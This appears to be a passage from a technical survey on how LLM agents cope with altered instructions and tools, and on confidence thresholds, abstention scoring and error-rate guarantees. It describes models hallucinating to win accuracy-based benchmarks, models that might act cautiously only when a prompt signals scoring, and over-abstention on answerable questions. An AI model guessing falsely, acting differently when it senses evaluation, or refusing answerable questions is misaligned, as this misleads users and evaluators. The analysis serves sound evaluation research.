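An agent has more chances to notice a problem, because it can look things up and check its work. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which has professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks that use several software tools. Each task had 12 altered versions, made by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making something incorrect in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. If the missing information was essential, the agent could still succeed by asking for it.

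Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. The average went from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, at 88.0, but had the largest relative loss, 46.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol started at 85.5 and lost 5.7%. Each model attempted each unaltered task once, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the averages.

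Errors that trigger no warning may lower an agent's success rate the most. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about 5. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only about 20 cases of each kind and the tasks differed.

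Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two and identified a definite problem in one, where it gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. Its most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

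This is good evidence that the agent usually failed without any visible warning, but much weaker evidence about agents in general, because it covers only one model, which the researchers chose for its large loss. Some of the 30 failures may also have been due to ordinary variation between runs. And an agent that expresses no doubt isn't necessarily confident, since nobody asked how confident it was. Princeton's researchers had agents rate their confidence after each task. Doing this after both the original and altered tasks would show whether confidence falls when an agent fails. The evaluator would need to include successful runs, because doubt is a useful warning only if it is more common in failures.

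## Deciding which answers to accept

In selective prediction, a system accepts every answer whose confidence reaches a threshold and withholds the rest. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more questions unanswered, so whoever sets it has to weigh errors against unanswered questions.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of questions whose answers the system accepts. Risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts graded answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. The table gives five points on such a curve for an imaginary model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right.

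| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1% |
| 90% | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 700 | 42 | 70% | 6% |
| 50% | 850 | 102 | 85% | 12% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

The right-hand end of the curve is always the model's ordinary error rate, here 20%. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 80%, then climb to 20%. If confidence carried no information, the curve would be flat at 20%, and withholding answers would not reduce the risk. Real curves lie between these extremes. The left-hand end is unreliable because a single mistake among the ten most confident answers puts the risk at 10%.

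Evaluators often reduce the curve to its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. AURC falls when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is useless. It also uses only the order of the confidence values. Two models' curves can cross, so someone who needs 90% coverage should compare the curves at 90%.

### From costs to a threshold

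The curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage are available, and the costs of the application determine which is best. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. Conversely, if a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*).

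The next table applies four penalties to the same 1,000 answers.

| Confidence threshold | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 297 | 294 | 288 | 270 |
| 90% | 490 | 480 | 460 | **400** |
| 75% | 658 | 616 | **532** | 280 |
| 50% | 748 | **646** | 442 | −170 |
| None | **800** | 600 | 200 | −1,000 |

The best threshold in each column equals *t* because this model is fairly well calibrated. An overconfident model needs a higher threshold. If its answers at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the best threshold for a penalty of 3 is 90%.

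Abstaining may also carry a penalty, for instance when a person has to answer the question instead. If that penalty is *c* points, the threshold drops to (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, the system should accept answers that are at least 65% likely to be right.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks use the "no penalty" column. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still hallucinate (present plausible falsehoods as fact). Developers choose models by their benchmark scores, and models that guess score higher. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.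 The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score below an answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the article, shows the effect in two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy is higher for o4-mini, but if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, o4-mini scores −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Declining every question would score 0, which is better than either model did.

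Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. They would do this in the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests of hallucination. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they are heavily penalised. When the prompts for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini stated that only correct answers count, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

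They also tested the idea on four leading models of 2025, along with a simple check in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This table shows the average score per question on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Question alone | Scoring rule stated | Two-answer check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
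| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and for Grok 4 and Claude it helped about as much as the check, which needs extra model calls. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions they should have declined.

When answers were scored by ordinary accuracy and the prompt stated no rule, the check lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, which is the disincentive Kalai and colleagues describe. They report that the check raised accuracy slightly once the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. But there the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so this result does not show that abstention stops lowering accuracy.

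### Calibration error and hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which its makers regard as a possible sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject this use of the metric by considering a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible if they are all right, even though it then never hallucinates.

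Both cases are logically sound, and they matter most when people see every answer regardless of the model's confidence. A system that applies a threshold would accept nothing from either model. The first model's false answers would therefore do no harm, but the system would also reject the second model's answers, which are all correct. Calibration error thus indicates whether a confidence threshold corresponds to the accuracy it implies. The evaluator has to count wrong answers and abstentions separately to find out how often a model asserts falsehoods.

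### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a test that does is less realistic. They also acknowledge that sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". A model could also learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties, and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Running the same questions with and without the penalty rule would show whether this happens.

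Another objection is that rewarding abstention too much can make models abstain indiscriminately, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They add that few benchmarks reward abstention, so a model trained on them may not generalise well. On SimpleQA, a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten all four models at a penalty of 3, which shows that the first danger is real. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to abstain on answerable satellite-image questions looks like a mild case. Publishing coverage next to the score, and including a version with no penalty, would expose a model that abstains too much.

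It is also hard to show that scoring rules are why models still guess. The evidence that benchmarks reward guessing is very strong, since it follows from the rules themselves, but the evidence that this causes models to guess is weaker, because the experiments changed only prompts and procedures, not training. AbstentionBench gives some support for a causal link, as it found that models abstained less after training that rewarded checkable correct answers.

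### A score for every penalty at once

A penalty suits one application, while a benchmark has many users with different costs. The Behavioral Alignment Score, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) introduce in *BAS*, averages over all of them. It assumes that a user with threshold *t* accepts an answer if its stated confidence *s* is at least *t*, applies the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) to errors, and gives every *t* from 0 to 1 equal weight. Only thresholds below *s* contribute, so each answer scores

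*s* if it is right, and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong.

Under this rule, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.9. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.4 at 90% and −3.6 at 99%. If the stated confidence is *s* and the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* = *p*, so the best strategy is to state the true chance of being right.

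Wu and colleagues compared twelve models on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions and on problems from AIME, the mathematics exam. Every model had a negative score on SimpleQA, so averaged over all thresholds, a user would have done better to ignore its stated confidence than to rely on it. The larger models had positive scores on the medical questions, which are multiple-choice. On AIME, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, roughly what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 99.9% confidence every time. OpenAI's gpt-oss got 75% right and scored 0.57. Models with similar calibration error or AURC sometimes had very different scores, because a few extremely confident mistakes have little effect on those measures.

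The same sensitivity is also a weakness. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so the evaluator has to cap confidence below 100%. The penalty for that mistake is 5.9 with a cap of 99.9% and 8.2 with a cap of 99.99%. When models often claim certainty, the choice of cap can greatly change the result.

BAS also uses stated confidence without adjusting it. Of the two models compared earlier, model A (always 80% confident) scores 0.48 and model B (60% when right, 50% when wrong) scores 0.44. Yet a threshold of 55% would accept all of B's right answers and none of its wrong ones. BAS is a good guide for users who will act on the stated number, but a poor one for those who will first choose a threshold from data. Wu and colleagues allow for other weightings of *t*, which would suit, for example, a hospital that cares only about thresholds above 95%.

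### A guarantee on the error rate

If a threshold is chosen using a finite test set and 2% of the accepted answers in that set are wrong, the true error rate may be higher. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, account for this by using an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Their method works with any confidence signal, calibrated or not.

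1. Set aside questions with known answers, run the model on them, and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with those counts.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this upper limit below the target. If none does, report that the target is out of reach.

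When there are few or no errors, an evaluator can work out by hand how many accepted answers are needed to show that a target is met. Suppose the target is "at most 5% wrong", the evaluator has fixed a single threshold in advance, and all 59 accepted answers are right. If the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of getting 59 right answers in a row would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The evaluator can therefore claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 answers the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. One error raises the number of answers needed to 93, and two raise it to 124.

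These figures use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is calculated from the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers. Dong and Shinnou also tested a simpler formula, Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(1/*γ*) ÷ (2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of accepted answers and *γ* is the permitted chance that the resulting limit is too low. With Hoeffding's formula, the same claim requires 600 accepted answers without an error, so there is little reason to use it for low error rates.

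They tested seven open models on two question-answering datasets, using semantic entropy as the confidence signal. For each model, they randomly split the questions 100 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with a target of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson limit.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything (%) | Splits that gave a threshold | Errors among accepted answers (%) | Questions answered (%) |
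|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8 | 100 | 4.4 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 100 | 4.3 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 100 | 4.1 | 39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7 | 14 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0 | 0 | – | – |

The guarantee held for the first three models, but Vicuna-13B shows its limit. The method will rarely return a bad threshold, but returning none counts as a success, so most of the thresholds it does return could still be bad. When a target is barely attainable, the method finds a threshold mainly in splits where the model happened to do well, and errors in the test half can then exceed the target.

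The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. On the other dataset, TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. The certified error rate would be too low if the grader accepted wrong answers, and usually too high if the answer key contained mistakes.

### Trying many thresholds

The figure of 59 holds for a single threshold fixed in advance. An evaluator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most favourable one has up to 20 chances to be misled by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof accounts for this with the Bonferroni correction. With 20 thresholds, each limit has to hold with 99.75% confidence, which raises the number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 117. With 100 thresholds the number is 149, so it grows slowly as thresholds are added.

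Another valid approach is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full 95%, and stop at the first failure. The first threshold must accept well over 59 answers, or its test will almost certainly fail. Dong and Shinnou say they used this approach in their experiments, but the procedure they print tests every observed confidence score, continues after failures, and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Their proof doesn't cover that version, which gives bad thresholds more chances to pass by luck. An evaluator with plenty of data can avoid the issue by choosing a threshold on one half of the questions and certifying it on the other.

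### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods set the threshold using ranks instead of error counts. Xu and colleagues choose what share of questions the model should answer, say 50%, and set the threshold at the matching point in the ranked confidence scores of *n* held-out questions. The model then answers a new question of the same kind with a probability between 50% and 50% plus 1/(*n* + 1). To limit errors, they use the share of the model's right answers that pass the threshold. If the model is right on 60% of all questions and 75% of its right answers pass, accuracy among accepted answers is about 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or 90%.

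The guarantee on how many questions get answered holds exactly on average over possible held-out sets. The accuracy guarantee is weaker because the formula treats the 60% measured on the held-out questions as the true accuracy. With 100 held-out questions, that figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Across six datasets, accepted answers were right 75% of the time on average, which was better than the competing methods.

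It also matters which error rate a guarantee covers. An earlier conformal method, by Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, limits the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only 10% of the questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

### When future questions are different

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the held-out and future questions are random draws from the same source, but adversarial questions break this assumption.

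In the earlier example of altered questions, 5 of the 170 high-confidence answers to the original questions were wrong. That result would support a claim of at most 6.1% errors, but the rate on the altered versions was 15%. The calculation would be correct, but only for the original set of questions.

Adversarial selection is even more damaging. In the imaginary set of 1,000 answers, a confidence threshold of 90% gave a risk of 2%. Suppose somebody builds a test from the 200 questions that the model got wrong. Ten of those answers meet the same threshold and all ten are wrong, so the risk is now 100%. Rerunning the model would lower that figure if some of the errors were due to chance, but the original guarantee doesn't limit the risk on the new test.

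The most direct remedy is to choose the threshold on held-out adversarial questions of the kind the system will face. The guarantee then applies to that kind of question, though the threshold will usually be stricter and the target may be unachievable. The 59 error-free answers should come from 59 different original questions, because variants of one question are not independent. The remedy fails against an opponent who adapts, because a threshold chosen on one kind of distractor could easily fail on the next, just as Jia and Liang's retrained model failed when the distractors changed.

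Error rates should be calculated separately for each group of questions because the overall rate can hide a high error rate in a rare group. If 900 accepted answers to ordinary questions have a 2% error rate and 100 accepted answers to altered questions have a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, which looks acceptable. A threshold that keeps every group below 5% also keeps any mixture of those groups below 5%, so it remains valid if altered questions become more common. Calculating separate rates requires more data. With five groups, each needs about 90 error-free accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that all five error rates are below 5%.

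Reweighting needs less new data, but the evaluator must know more about the mix of future questions. If half of the future accepted answers will be to altered questions, each altered item in the example can count five times and each ordinary item 0.56 times. The estimated error rate then rises from 4.8% to 16%. Because a few heavily weighted items dominate the result, the 1,000 answers carry only about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that is missing from the held-out set, because there are no answers to weight. It also suits adversarial selection poorly, because a question's chance of being included depends on whether a model fails it, which nobody can tell from the question alone.

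Of the three, separate group rates are the best default when the evaluator can name the kinds of question to expect, because they don't depend on guessing how common each kind will be. For kinds that nobody anticipated, the only protection is to keep checking after the system is in use. If people grade a random sample of 59 accepted answers each month, they will find about two errors when the error rate is 3% and about nine when it is 15%. A change that large is hard to miss, but the system will already have accepted the month's other wrong answers.
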